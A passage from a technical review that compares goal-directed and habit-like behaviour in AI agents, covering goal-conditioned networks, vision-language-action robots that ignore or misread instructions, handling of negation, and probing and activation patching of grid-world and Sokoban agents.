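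However, an agent that enters the goal from nearby may still fail to reach it from farther away, because it may get stuck on the way. One network in the main experiment reached one goal from every start, but for another goal a diagonal step away, it ended up in the same wrong place from most starts. Dash examined 7,760 combinations of network and goal, including some from larger grids and grids with walls. In 54% of them, at least half of the squares led to a single wrong destination, and fewer led to the goal.

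These failures can be mistaken for habit when an experimenter swaps the goal. Suppose the goal changes from square A to square B and the agent still ends up at A. It may have kept a habit from pursuing A, or the network's faulty values for B may lead it there. The experimenter can check by testing networks that had the same practice with B but never had A as a goal. If they end up at A just as often, the earlier pursuit of A is not the cause. It also helps to count separately how often the agent stops going to A and how often it reaches B, since an agent can give up A without being able to reach B.

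### New settings of a familiar input

Shuvaev and colleagues also trained a single network on caps from 1 to 10, with the cap as an extra input. The network changed strategy as soon as the cap changed. When they set the cap to 15, a value the network had never received, the agent circled the four rooms as before but waited two extra steps in one of them. This loop earns 3.36 per step, slightly more than the usual loop's 3.33. With a cap of 10, the same delay would have cut the average to 3.14, so training had not favoured it.

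Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the network extended what it had learned to a new motivational state. But they tested one network at one new cap, and its gain was less than 1%. It also did not find the best loop, since spending five steps in every room would earn 3.4 per step. The network's values may have shifted smoothly as the cap rose, until waiting in one room happened to have a slightly higher value than moving on. This could occur without the network predicting that the other weights could now grow further.

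Schaul and colleagues ran an earlier test of new settings in 2015, in the original work on UVFAs. They trained a UVFA on the values for 29 pellets in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, with a pellet's position on the screen as the goal input. It produced plausible values for pellets elsewhere in the maze. Interpolation could explain this, because if the network has learned how to respond to pellets on either side of a new one, an intermediate response will often be right.

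In 2018, Borsa and colleagues ran a harder test in the room with four types of object. In training, the agents received only four sets of weights, each with a 1 for one type of object and a 0 for the others. The experimenters then stopped training the agents and gave them new weights. Some were negative, although no object had reduced the agents' reward in training.

All the agents did quite well, including two plain UVFAs that received the weights as an ordinary input, but the agents with successor features did considerably better. They worked best when they used the new weights to evaluate each of the four behaviours they had learned for the training weights. Adding a fifth behaviour, the one the network associated with the new weights, sometimes made them worse, especially when some weights were negative. Borsa and colleagues think this was probably because the network's forecasts for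 the fifth behaviour were inaccurate.

The new weights were closer to what the successor-feature agents had trained on than they seem. While an agent collected the first type of object, its network also learned to predict what the agent would collect if it behaved optimally for other weights, drawn at random from around (1, 0, 0, 0). Some of these random weights would have been slightly negative. When the experimenters drew them from a wider range, the agents that relied only on the fifth behaviour improved a great deal and almost matched those that reused the four old ones. As with relabelling, an agent can learn about a set of weights that none of its tasks used.

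A table with four rows cannot explain success on negative weights. It would treat (1, −1, 0, 0) like the closest training weights, (1, 0, 0, 0), so the agent would collect the first type of object and ignore the second, sometimes picking one up by accident. To avoid the second type, a plain UVFA would need to extend what it had learned. It may be enough that its value for approaching an object rose as the object's weight went from 0 to 1 in training. If this relation continues below 0, the value of approaching falls and the agent turns away. The network would then have learned how an input number should affect its movements, without predicting that it would collect anything. With successor features, multiplying the forecasts by the weights produces the avoidance directly, provided the forecasts are accurate.

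Ordinary devaluation would be easier for these agents than the test they took. Suppose the weights start at (1, 1, 0, 0) and the experimenter makes the first type of object worthless. The new weights, (0, 1, 0, 0), are one of the four sets used in training, so the agents would have practised the devalued condition. Only the condition before devaluation would be new to them. A demanding test therefore requires checking which of the two conditions was absent from training.

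### Outcomes passed but never pursued

Training can also include an outcome many times without ever setting it as a goal. In another of their 2015 experiments, Schaul and colleagues trained a UVFA for the four-room maze on goals in only three of the rooms. Squares in the fourth room appeared in training only as starting points. The network could still guide an agent to goals there. It used the same features for goals and states and shared some of the processing between them, so what it had learned about a square as a starting point also helped when that square became the goal.

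In *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), the goal input names the object to find but doesn't indicate where it is. Each maze contains 20 objects, and the network has to have learned where they are in that maze. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training. The other five never did, though the agents passed them many times on the way to something else. Lampinen and colleagues named the problem after the latent learning experiments with rats.

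They trained agents in two ways:

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reward for reaching the named object | Copying the best route to the named object |
| Mazes | 3,072, some far more frequent than others | 100, all equally frequent |
| Size of a maze | 7 × 7 rooms | 5 × 5 rooms |
| What the agent sees | An image of the 5 × 5 squares around it | The same area as text characters |
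| Goals in one episode | Five in a row in the same maze | One |

The design rules out some uninteresting explanations for failure. Each maze had a different set of five held-out objects, so the agents had practised looking for every object in at least one maze, and every name was familiar. Training also required the networks to reproduce what they saw, so they could not simply ignore objects that were not goals. For comparison, Lampinen and colleagues tested the agents on the 15 objects they had practised in each maze, from new starting places.

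With both kinds of training, the agents reached held-out objects much less often than practised ones. They found some, but an agent that just wanders around a maze will sometimes find an object, so part of this success required no knowledge of where the objects were.

The result shows that the outcome of a goal swap depends heavily on which goals are chosen. If the experimenter replaces one practised object with another, the agent may change direction at once and appear goal-directed. If the new goal is one of the five held-out objects in the same maze, the same agent will often fail, even though it has passed the object many times. An agent that succeeds with practised objects may therefore have learned a separate set of routes for each goal, rather than learning where everything is and applying this knowledge to its current goal. However, Lampinen and colleagues measured whether the agents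 reached the new object, which doesn't show whether those that failed had at least stopped heading for the old one.

The difference from Schaul and colleagues' fourth room probably comes from what the goal input contains. A position shows which practised goals are nearby and may share features with states the network has already learned about, whereas an object's name doesn't provide this information. But even with coordinates as input, Dash's networks could succeed at one goal and fail at another a diagonal step away.

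Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agents records of past episodes as extra input. The program selected episodes relevant to the current task, so the agents did not have to find them. The agents' success on held-out objects rose significantly with both kinds of training, though it stayed well below their success on practised objects. So the agents' past experience contained useful information about where the held-out objects were, and the agents could use some of it when it was in their input, but not nearly as well when it had only shaped their parameters.

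However, an agent could succeed with these records without planning. For the imitation agents, the program chose episodes that started near the agent's current position and in which the held-out object came into view. An agent could follow the recorded route until it saw the object and then turn towards it, which requires much less than working out a new route.

The agents also had to learn to use the records. When the reinforcement-learning agents trained with only one goal per episode, they failed on held-out objects even with the right records. With five goals in a row in one maze, an agent benefits from remembering what is on the way to the first object, because it may be the next goal. The reinforcement-learning agents also did not do well when they trained on only 100 mazes instead of 3,072. The successful agents had therefore practised this type of problem thousands of times, although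 never with these objects in these mazes. They resemble the agent that keeps a record of which lever last opened which tray. They learned a general way of using a record, which a list of responses to particular goals cannot provide.

A simpler experiment by the same group tested whether a network that has information can also use it. Lampinen and colleagues made 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 input symbols into output symbols, and trained a network to recite the codebooks and encode messages with them. For some codebooks, certain pairs of symbols appeared in the recited list but never in an encoded message. After training, the network could recite these pairs. It could also encode messages with them if the list was in its input, and it did very well when the program retrieved the list for it. Without the list, its success rate was close to zero.

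For devaluation, this means that a network can represent which outcome follows an action but fail to use that information when a new goal requires it. Asking the network what each lever delivers would therefore not establish how it chooses a lever. Similarly, the theorem by Richens and colleagues does not show that an agent with a world model uses it.

Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that networks always fail in this way. In another of their tests, a network without retrieval did fairly well on facts it had never seen stated when associations pointed to the answer. For example, a network that has learned that other birds have wings may attribute wings to eagles because "eagle" and "bird" often occur together. They also cite cases where language models combined facts from separate documents, though usually with low success rates. They suspect that the variety of the training data affects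 how far a network can generalize. They trained their own networks from scratch on narrow tasks, so an agent with much broader training could do better.

### Goals that enter only after training

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, trained a simulated robot from reward alone, with no goal input. During this training, another part of the robot's network learned to predict what the robot sees now and what it will see next. The predictions and the robot's actions both depend on a pair of numbers that Han and colleagues call the "intention". In ordinary behaviour, the robot draws its intention at random from a fixed distribution.

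To give the robot a goal, the experimenters specify what it should see. The robot then chooses its actions as follows:

1. It tries out an intention and predicts the observations that would follow.
2. It compares these predictions with the observation it is supposed to reach.
3. It adjusts the intention to reduce the mismatch, with a penalty for moving too far from the distribution it used in training.
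4. It acts on the intention it has found, and continues to revise it as new observations come in.

The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. Han and colleagues present the method as a way for an agent to switch from seeking reward to pursuing goals without further training. Like Sobal and colleagues' planner, the robot cannot have stored a response to each goal, because it had no goals in training. If it reliably reaches a new target, it must have used its predictions to get there.

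The search has a limit similar to the problem with stored policies. The robot chooses among intentions that correspond to behaviour it learned while seeking reward. If it never learned to go to some part of its environment, there may be no intention that takes it there, however accurate its predictions are. Han and colleagues emphasize learning varied behaviour in the first phase, which should make this problem less common.

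The robot's network can also pass or fail the test depending on how it is run. When the robot draws its intention at random, nothing in the network's input represents an outcome's value, so the robot would keep working for an outcome that had become worthless until it was retrained. When it searches for an intention that leads to a specified observation, changing the target immediately changes what it searches for. Han and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour habitual because it has no goal input, not because it has failed a devaluation test.

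### A proposed test with brief and long training

The studies so far vary the distance between training and test but provide little evidence about overtraining, which makes rats insensitive to devaluation. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose, but have not run, an experiment that would address this gap. They ask what evidence would justify treating an agent as a model of a psychiatric condition. Their example is compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences.

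In this design, an agent learns from reward which response to make to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless in one of two ways. The first is to remove its reward in a separate phase without announcing the change, which resembles making a rat sick in another cage. The second is to tell the agent by changing its goal input. An extinction test follows.

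Suppose the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome. Schulz and Scheuber compare two explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns what | Effect of silencing the path from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists after brief and long training alike | Impaired | Still persists |
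| Excess habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

The first two columns concern behaviour, which Schulz and Scheuber consider weak evidence because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. An agent trained on text may also have read descriptions of habits and could produce the expected pattern by imitating them. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose giving an untrained copy the whole training history in words. If this copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, reading about the training was enough to produce the effect.

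The third column avoids the problem because the agent's input stays the same while the experimenter changes its network. But the experimenter must be able to tell the network's goal-directed part from its habitual part. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that this is rarely possible in current networks, since the same components tend to serve many functions.

The comparison between brief and long training needs no such access, and a network with reward weights would suit it. One copy of the network would train briefly and another for longer, with both outcomes always worth something. Each copy would then receive a weight of zero for one outcome. If only the copy with long training kept working for the worthless outcome, the network would have reproduced the effect of overtraining in rats. The experimenter would have to keep zero weights out of training, whereas the experiments by Shuvaev and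 Borsa and their colleagues included them. Otherwise longer training could have the opposite effect, because it would also give the network more practice at giving up worthless outcomes.

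## Agents that follow instructions

A network has to learn from training what an instruction means, as it does with reward weights fed into a UVFA, and it may learn something else or ignore the instruction. An experimenter has to check that instructions affect an agent's behaviour at all before testing whether the agent gives up an outcome because an instruction has devalued it.

### From a sentence to a goal input

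*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple agent that acts in a simulated 3D room. One network turns the agent's view into a list of numbers. A second processes the instruction word by word and adds 128 numbers to the list. A third, which has a memory, turns the combined list into a probability for each of 26 actions. An instruction such as "find a toothbrush" therefore takes the place of *g* in a goal-conditioned policy, and the agent learns from reward how the instruction should affect its actions.

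Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. To build one, designers take a network trained on images and text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction. The network splits the camera images and the instruction into small units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets each token get information from others. In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the instruction can affect the robot's movements by two routes. The image tokens can get the name of an object from the instruction and pass the object's location to the tokens that represent the upcoming movements. The movement tokens can also get information directly from the instruction.

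The robot learns by imitation to reproduce the demonstrator's movements. Unlike the reward-based training in most of the earlier experiments, imitation gives it no information about what the outcomes are worth.

### Three ways to devalue an outcome in words

Suppose a robot has learned to fetch soup from a closed left drawer and sauce from a closed right drawer. The three kinds of instruction that could make it give up the soup place different demands on it:

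- **"Fetch the sauce"** names a new target. The robot can obey by associating the word "sauce" with the right drawer.
- **"Fetch something, but not the soup"** forbids the old target. The robot has to respond to the word "not", or the word "soup" may send it to the left drawer.
- **"The soup is worthless now, but the sauce is worth as much as before"** mentions no drawer and gives no command. The robot has to work out that opening the left drawer is the action to drop.

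Like the slips-of-action task, the third instruction devalues something that is out of sight when the robot chooses. It works only if the robot already has a general goal, such as collecting as much value as possible, because a robot trained only on commands has no reason to act on a remark about soup.

The robot experiments described here used the first two kinds of instruction. Many of the robots failed even when the experimenter only named a new target.

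### Robots that ignore their instructions

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, contain ten tasks each. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the standard test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, the same objects and only slightly different starting positions. A robot could therefore succeed by recognizing the scene and repeating the movements that went with it in training.

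Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this by removing the instructions. In a separate test, they kept the familiar scenes but asked for a different task that was possible in each scene. They counted how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one:

| Policy | Success with normal instructions | Success with no instruction | Success with no instruction, Goal suite only | New task named: does the new task | New task named: does the old task |
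|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.2% of the time without an instruction and 98.4% with one. Results on the Goal suite were very different because all its tasks share one scene. A robot that always did the same one of the suite's ten tasks would succeed 10% of the time, and none of the three models did noticeably better without an instruction.

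*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a modified π0 that received "do something" in place of every instruction. The model succeeded on 96.2% of attempts in the Object suite but only 5.4% in the Goal suite. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also found that OpenVLA-OFT barely needed instructions in the Object suite, but they report a large drop without instructions only in the Long suite.

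The last two columns of the table describe a goal swap. All three robots did the old task far more often than the new one. In Fei and colleagues' version of this test, for example, a robot that was supposed to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the robot still reached for the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle from the scene, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood.

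When Fang and colleagues removed the object of the old task from the scene, the robots' average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. Their failures on new tasks were therefore not entirely due to a lack of skill, and the old target had apparently been drawing them away from the new one.

It is also ambiguous when an agent's behaviour changes after a new instruction. When Fei and colleagues reworded instructions without changing the task, π0's success fell from 94.2% to 61.0%, so an unfamiliar sentence can disrupt a robot without conveying a new goal. If a robot stops fetching soup after being told that soup is worthless, the experimenter needs to check that it still fetches sauce. This check serves the same purpose as the second lever in an experiment with rats.

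### How a scene can replace the instruction

*APT* (2026) gives a short proof of why training can produce a robot that ignores its instructions. Let *v* be what the robot sees, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the demonstrated action. The entropy H(a | v) measures how uncertain the action is given the view, and H(a | v, ℓ) measures the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known as well. Then

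0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The middle expression measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action. It cannot exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the view. If each scene comes with only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores instructions can fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses them. If a scene comes with one instruction in 99% of demonstrations and another in the remaining 1%, the instruction provides at most 0.08 bits of information about the action. With ten equally common instructions in one scene, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, it can provide up to 3.3 bits.

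The proof shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still do almost as well in training, but not that training has to produce such a policy. *APT* argues that it tends to, because a policy that uses only vision is simpler. This tendency seems to vary between networks, since π0 lost most of its success without instructions, while OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its own. However, π0 may have failed partly because a missing instruction was an unfamiliar input.

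A robot can also use its instruction and still do the old task. Fang and colleagues describe the choice of action with Bayes' rule:

P(a | v, ℓ) ∝ P(a | v) · P(ℓ | a, v)

The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the scene alone makes reaching for the soup 95% likely and reaching for the sauce 5% likely. If "pick up the sauce" fits reaching for the sauce ten times as well as it fits reaching for the soup, the robot reaches for the sauce only 34% of the time. The instruction would have to fit 19 times as well for the two actions to be equally likely.

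Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's effect by calculating the robot's movements with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. On the new tasks, π0.5's success rose from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only network supplied the no-instruction movements. Both versions still did the old task more often than the new one.

A robot that keeps fetching the old target behaves like a rat with a habit, but overtraining need not be the cause. The limit in the proof depends on how well the scene predicts the instruction, not on the amount of practice. More demonstrations of the same kind would therefore leave it unchanged, while demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene would raise it. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) applies this idea as a remedy, pairing one view with several instructions. The demonstrations often lack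 the right movements for such a pair, so the method teaches the robot the required skill with demonstrations from elsewhere.

### Going where the object used to be

A robot may respond to a new instruction without looking for the object that the instruction names. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) by recording where the gripper first closed. In one test, they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

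The robots could have been following either the scene or the instruction, so in a second test Zhang and colleagues kept the scene and requested a different object in it. Three robots, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the place associated with the scene's original task. The other three (π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5) went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

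The robots in the second group behaved like the agent with a two-row table, using each sentence to retrieve a stored destination. They would have appeared to pass a simple goal swap, because they gave up the old target as soon as the instruction changed and would have reached the new object if it had been in its usual place. Moving the objects reveals this strategy, just as swapping the outcomes of the levers does.

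For π0.5, Zhang and colleagues could show that the instruction had two competing effects. They blocked each of its routes to the robot's movements in turn and counted reaches to moved objects, leaving out any that a stored destination could explain:

| Route blocked | Reaches to a moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| From the instruction through the image | 0 |
| Directly from the instruction to the movements | 64 |

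The route through the image helped the robot find the object, while the direct route pulled it towards the object's old location. In the original scenes, where both routes led to the same place, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Training did not require the robot to separate finding an object from remembering where the object usually stood.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first effect and removed the second, without retraining the network. π0.5's success on the Object suite with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. It had never reached the moved milk in 50 attempts and now reached it in 46. But it got no better at reaching the barbecue sauce, apparently because the network barely linked that name to the right object in the image. The same failure can therefore have different causes for different objects in one network.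 Strengthening the whole instruction, as Fang and colleagues had done, reduced reaches to the moved alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, because it also strengthened the tendency to reach towards the old place.

Even a robot that found every moved object would have shown only that it can match a word to something it sees and reach for it. When the objects are visible, the robot doesn't need to know which outcome an action brings. It would need to know this if the objects were inside closed drawers.

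### Forbidding an outcome

Hill and colleagues studied prohibitions by placing their agent in a room with two objects. The instruction "find a box" earned a reward for approaching the box, while "find a not box" earned one for approaching the other object. The agent learned the positive instruction for every object but the negated one for only some of them. The experimenters then tested it on negated instructions for the remaining objects, where choosing at random would succeed half the time:

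| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on trained negations | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training on six objects, the agent was more likely to approach a forbidden object than to avoid it. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each negated phrase as a label for the other objects in its small training set, which would not help with a new word. After training on 100 objects, it seems to have learned something more general about "not", though it still made many mistakes.

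The same agent did much better at combining familiar verbs and nouns. After learning to find every object and lift some of them, it could lift the others with almost perfect accuracy. Reversing the effect of a noun was evidently harder than using the noun with another verb. So an agent might do well when an experimenter names a new target but fail when the experimenter forbids the old one.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, found a similar difference in VLAs. They trained three models on ordinary commands only. GR00T succeeded 71% of the time on ordinary commands but 1% of the time on negated ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The rates were 68% and 15% for π0, and 93% and 3% for π0.5. A real robot arm running π0.5 carried out 229 of 250 ordinary commands but only 31 of 250 negated ones. In 50 attempts, it never obeyed an instruction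 to put a bowl in the microwave "except the stainless-steel bowl".

These rates are so low that naming the excluded object probably drew the robots toward it. In the examples that Li and colleagues illustrate, the robot does what the instruction forbids. We can't tell from the success rates alone how often this happened, because a dropped object and a forbidden one both count as failures.

Li and colleagues then added small trainable layers to the networks. For each negated sentence, they wrote one or more permitted commands and an excluded one. For example, they paired "Pick up the drink that is not red" with the permitted command "Pick up the drink that is green". They trained the new layers to make the network process the negated sentence much as it processed a permitted command. This training needed no demonstrations of negated commands. π0.5's success rate on negated commands rose to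 88% in simulation, and the real robot now carried out 222 of 250.

The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 attempts when asked for it, so it had not simply learned to avoid the excluded objects. But Li and colleagues tested it on the same negated sentences they had used in training, and most of these had only one permitted command, so it could have learned that "not red" means "green" in this scene. Replacing the green drink with a blue one would test whether it had learned to exclude red drinks.

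A general-purpose language model can also interpret the instruction before the robot receives it. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to rewrite each instruction for π0.5 based on the scene. Success on negated commands was 56%. Some rewrites identified the permitted object, but "place any food except the chips on the plate" became "place any food on the plate". If such a system passed a devaluation test, the language model might have determined which action to drop, while the robot only followed a new command.

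### "Avoid" clauses in formal task descriptions

Some agents receive their task as a formula in linear temporal logic, which combines statements about the world with terms such as "eventually", "until" and "not". In *DeepLTL* (2024), Jackermeier and Abate tested trained policies on randomly drawn formulas without further training. A typical task had the form "avoid *p*₁ until you reach *p*₂, then avoid *p*₃ until you reach *p*₄", where each *p* is a condition such as being in a particular region. Other tasks offered alternative ways to succeed.

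Such formulas make it easy to generate many different prohibitions. With ten regions, there are 5,040 ways to fill the four places in that task with different regions. A policy that succeeded on random examples after practising only a few of them probably wouldn't have a stored response for each. It could still succeed without predicting the outcomes of its actions if it had two general skills, moving towards one named region and steering around another.

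A formula can also express the difference between a worthless outcome and a forbidden one. Suppose an agent's task is "eventually reach A or eventually reach B", and it usually goes to A because A is closer. An experimenter can remove A's value by shortening the task to "eventually reach B", or forbid A by also adding "avoid A until you reach B". If A lies on the shortest path to B, the agent should walk through A after the first change and around it after the second. An agent that walks around A in both cases has treated a worthless outcome as one to avoid.

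The theorem by Richens and colleagues is also about goals of this form, which, they note, include instruction following. But robots that almost never fetch a newly named object are far from meeting the theorem's standard of success.

### Two readings of a pass

An agent that stops pursuing an outcome after its instruction changes may be choosing based on the outcome's new value, or it may have learned which behaviour goes with each instruction. It is hard to tell which by naming a new target or forbidding the old one, because either instruction nearly specifies what the agent should do. In a room with two objects, for example, "find a not box" amounts to naming the other object.

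The evidence from VLAs mostly favours the second reading. Several robots used instructions to retrieve old locations, and others learned to obey prohibitions by treating each one like a permitted command. The route through the image in π0.5 is a partial exception, since it let the robot respond to an object's current position. But the robot was still carrying out a command to reach an object, without comparing what different objects are worth.

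A statement that an outcome is worthless would provide a better test, provided that training had not already taught the robot how to respond to it. In the example with the drawers, the experimenter could train the robot to collect as much value as possible, and include statements that bread or milk was worthless but never soup or sauce. The test would then have these steps:

1. The experimenter states that the bread is worthless, which should not affect the choice between soup and sauce. This checks whether an unexpected sentence disrupts the robot.
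2. The experimenter states that the soup is worthless but the sauce is worth as much as before. The robot should stop opening the left drawer and continue to open the right one.
3. The experimenter exchanges the contents of the drawers in front of the robot, closes them and repeats the second statement. The robot should now open the left drawer.

A robot that passed the second step would have combined the statement with what it had learned about the drawers, unless it had come to treat "soup" as a label for the left drawer. The third step tests that possibility. The robot could pass both steps without planning, by keeping a record of what each drawer contains.

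Even this result would not show why the robot opened the left drawer before the soup lost its value. It may have been responding to the soup's value, or to the sight of a familiar pair of drawers. If it was the drawers, the new statement could have caused the robot to use the instruction for the first time, much as a large meal before a test may shift a rat from habit to goal-directed control.

An experimenter can partly check this by repeating the original task without an instruction. In LIBERO, π0.5 still succeeded about half the time, so in many cases the scene was enough to produce the behaviour. But this doesn't show that the instruction had no effect when it was present. If the scene and the instruction each lead the agent to the left drawer, removing either may change nothing, because the other still leads it there.

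## Looking inside the network for outcome predictions

When changing a network's input can't show whether the network relies on its instruction or on the scene, an experimenter can examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Goal-directed control and a learned rule for each goal may lead to the same choices, but they require different activity between the input and the choice.

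### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the left lever in the two-lever box leads to A, the right lever leads to B, and the reward weights change from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). A network under goal-directed control needs to forecast which outcome each lever leads to. This forecast should stay the same when the weights change, because the levers still work as before. Only the values the network gives to the outcomes should change. A network with a learned rule for each goal needs to distinguish the two goals and press the correct lever for each, but it doesn't need a forecast.

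The two explanations also predict different results if an experimenter exchanges the forecasts inside the network, so that the left lever now predicts B and the right lever predicts A:

| | Network that evaluates forecasts | Network with a rule for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of each lever's outcome | Present, and the same for both goals | Not needed |
| Effect of the exchange when A is worth 1 | Switches from left to right | Still presses left |
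| Effect of the exchange when A is worthless | Switches from right to left | Still presses right |

Erasing the forecasts should make a network that relies on them insensitive to devaluation. This result would support goal-directed control, but it wouldn't show that the agent plans step by step, because an agent with successor features also evaluates forecasts.

The experimenter needs to find a forecast of the outcome for both levers, including the one the network does not press. If the network always presses left to get A, any activity that accompanies a left press also predicts A, so the experimenter could mistake activity that only encodes the movement for a forecast of the outcome.

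### Reading activations and changing them

To read a quantity from activations, researchers use a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict the quantity. They record the activations in many situations, label each record with the correct answer, train the probe on some of the records and test it on others. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*. It multiplies these weights by the activations *g* and picks the answer with the highest score:

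scoreₖ = wₖ · g

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but the probe may be computing much of that answer itself. If the activations merely copied a picture of a puzzle, a large enough probe might learn to solve the puzzle. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes small and comparing them with probes trained on the network's raw input.

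Even a small probe can't show that the network uses the information. Lampinen and colleagues' network, for example, could reproduce pairs of symbols that it almost never used successfully when encoding a message.

A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds, by changing the activations while keeping the input the same. One method adds the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations. Another, called activation patching, copies in activations from a run with a different input. If the agent's choice changes as expected, the altered activations probably influence it. The experimenter needs a control, such as adding random numbers of a similar size, because any large disturbance might change the choice.

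### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid drawn in text, with symbols for the walls, its own position and the goal, and it had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The goal input was the position of the goal symbol, which varied between grids.

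The experimenters reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance. Exchanging the start and the goal resembles a goal swap, but the model had not practised on the original grid, so it had no habit to test for.

A task with a key came closer to devaluation. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. The experimenters then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Although 97.2% of its moves were correct, 75% of the mistaken ones were towards the key. In another task, the model had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.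 The prompt also explained how keys open doors, which may have made the key seem relevant.

The experimenters recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. One probe read what each square of the grid contained, and another read the model's upcoming moves:

| Quantity read | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
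| Next move (25% by guessing) | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The activations seem to have held more information about the surroundings before reasoning and more about the next move afterwards. The decoded map was blurry, often marking several squares near the goal as the goal. Decoding it also required a fairly flexible probe. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7%.

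The probe for upcoming moves predicted the first five exactly in 7.3% of cases before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This suggests that the activations contained some information about the route ahead, but a probe could also beat random guessing by learning which sequences are common, since routes often continue in a straight line.

On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But in an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance.

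Neither probe decoded a prediction of what each possible move would lead to. The map describes the present, and an agent following a learned rule would also produce a next move without predicting outcomes.

Patching did not fill this gap. The experimenters moved the agent or the goal so that a different first move became correct, then copied activations between the two versions. Copying the activations of any one of the language model's three tested layers never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once changed it every time. In 144 control runs where the correct move was the same in both versions, copying had no effect.

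The all-layer result is hard to interpret because the patches worked only at the grid symbols or just before the model gave its answer. Copying everything the model has computed about the grid is much like giving it the other grid, and copying everything just before the answer may only copy the chosen move. A network with a rule for each goal would respond the same way. The single-layer failures do not show that the map is unused either, since the model could have recovered the original information from the unpatched layers.

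### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for a causal role. The agent in the study plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent learned from reward and has no separate world model, but its network has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

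Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts at every square:

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

For both questions, the answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The linear probes used only the 32 activations at the square's position in one layer of the network, yet they did far better than probes trained on the raw board. The answers for all the squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

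These routes also changed in ways that suggest a search. In some examples, the agent's activity first showed a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, as expected if the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

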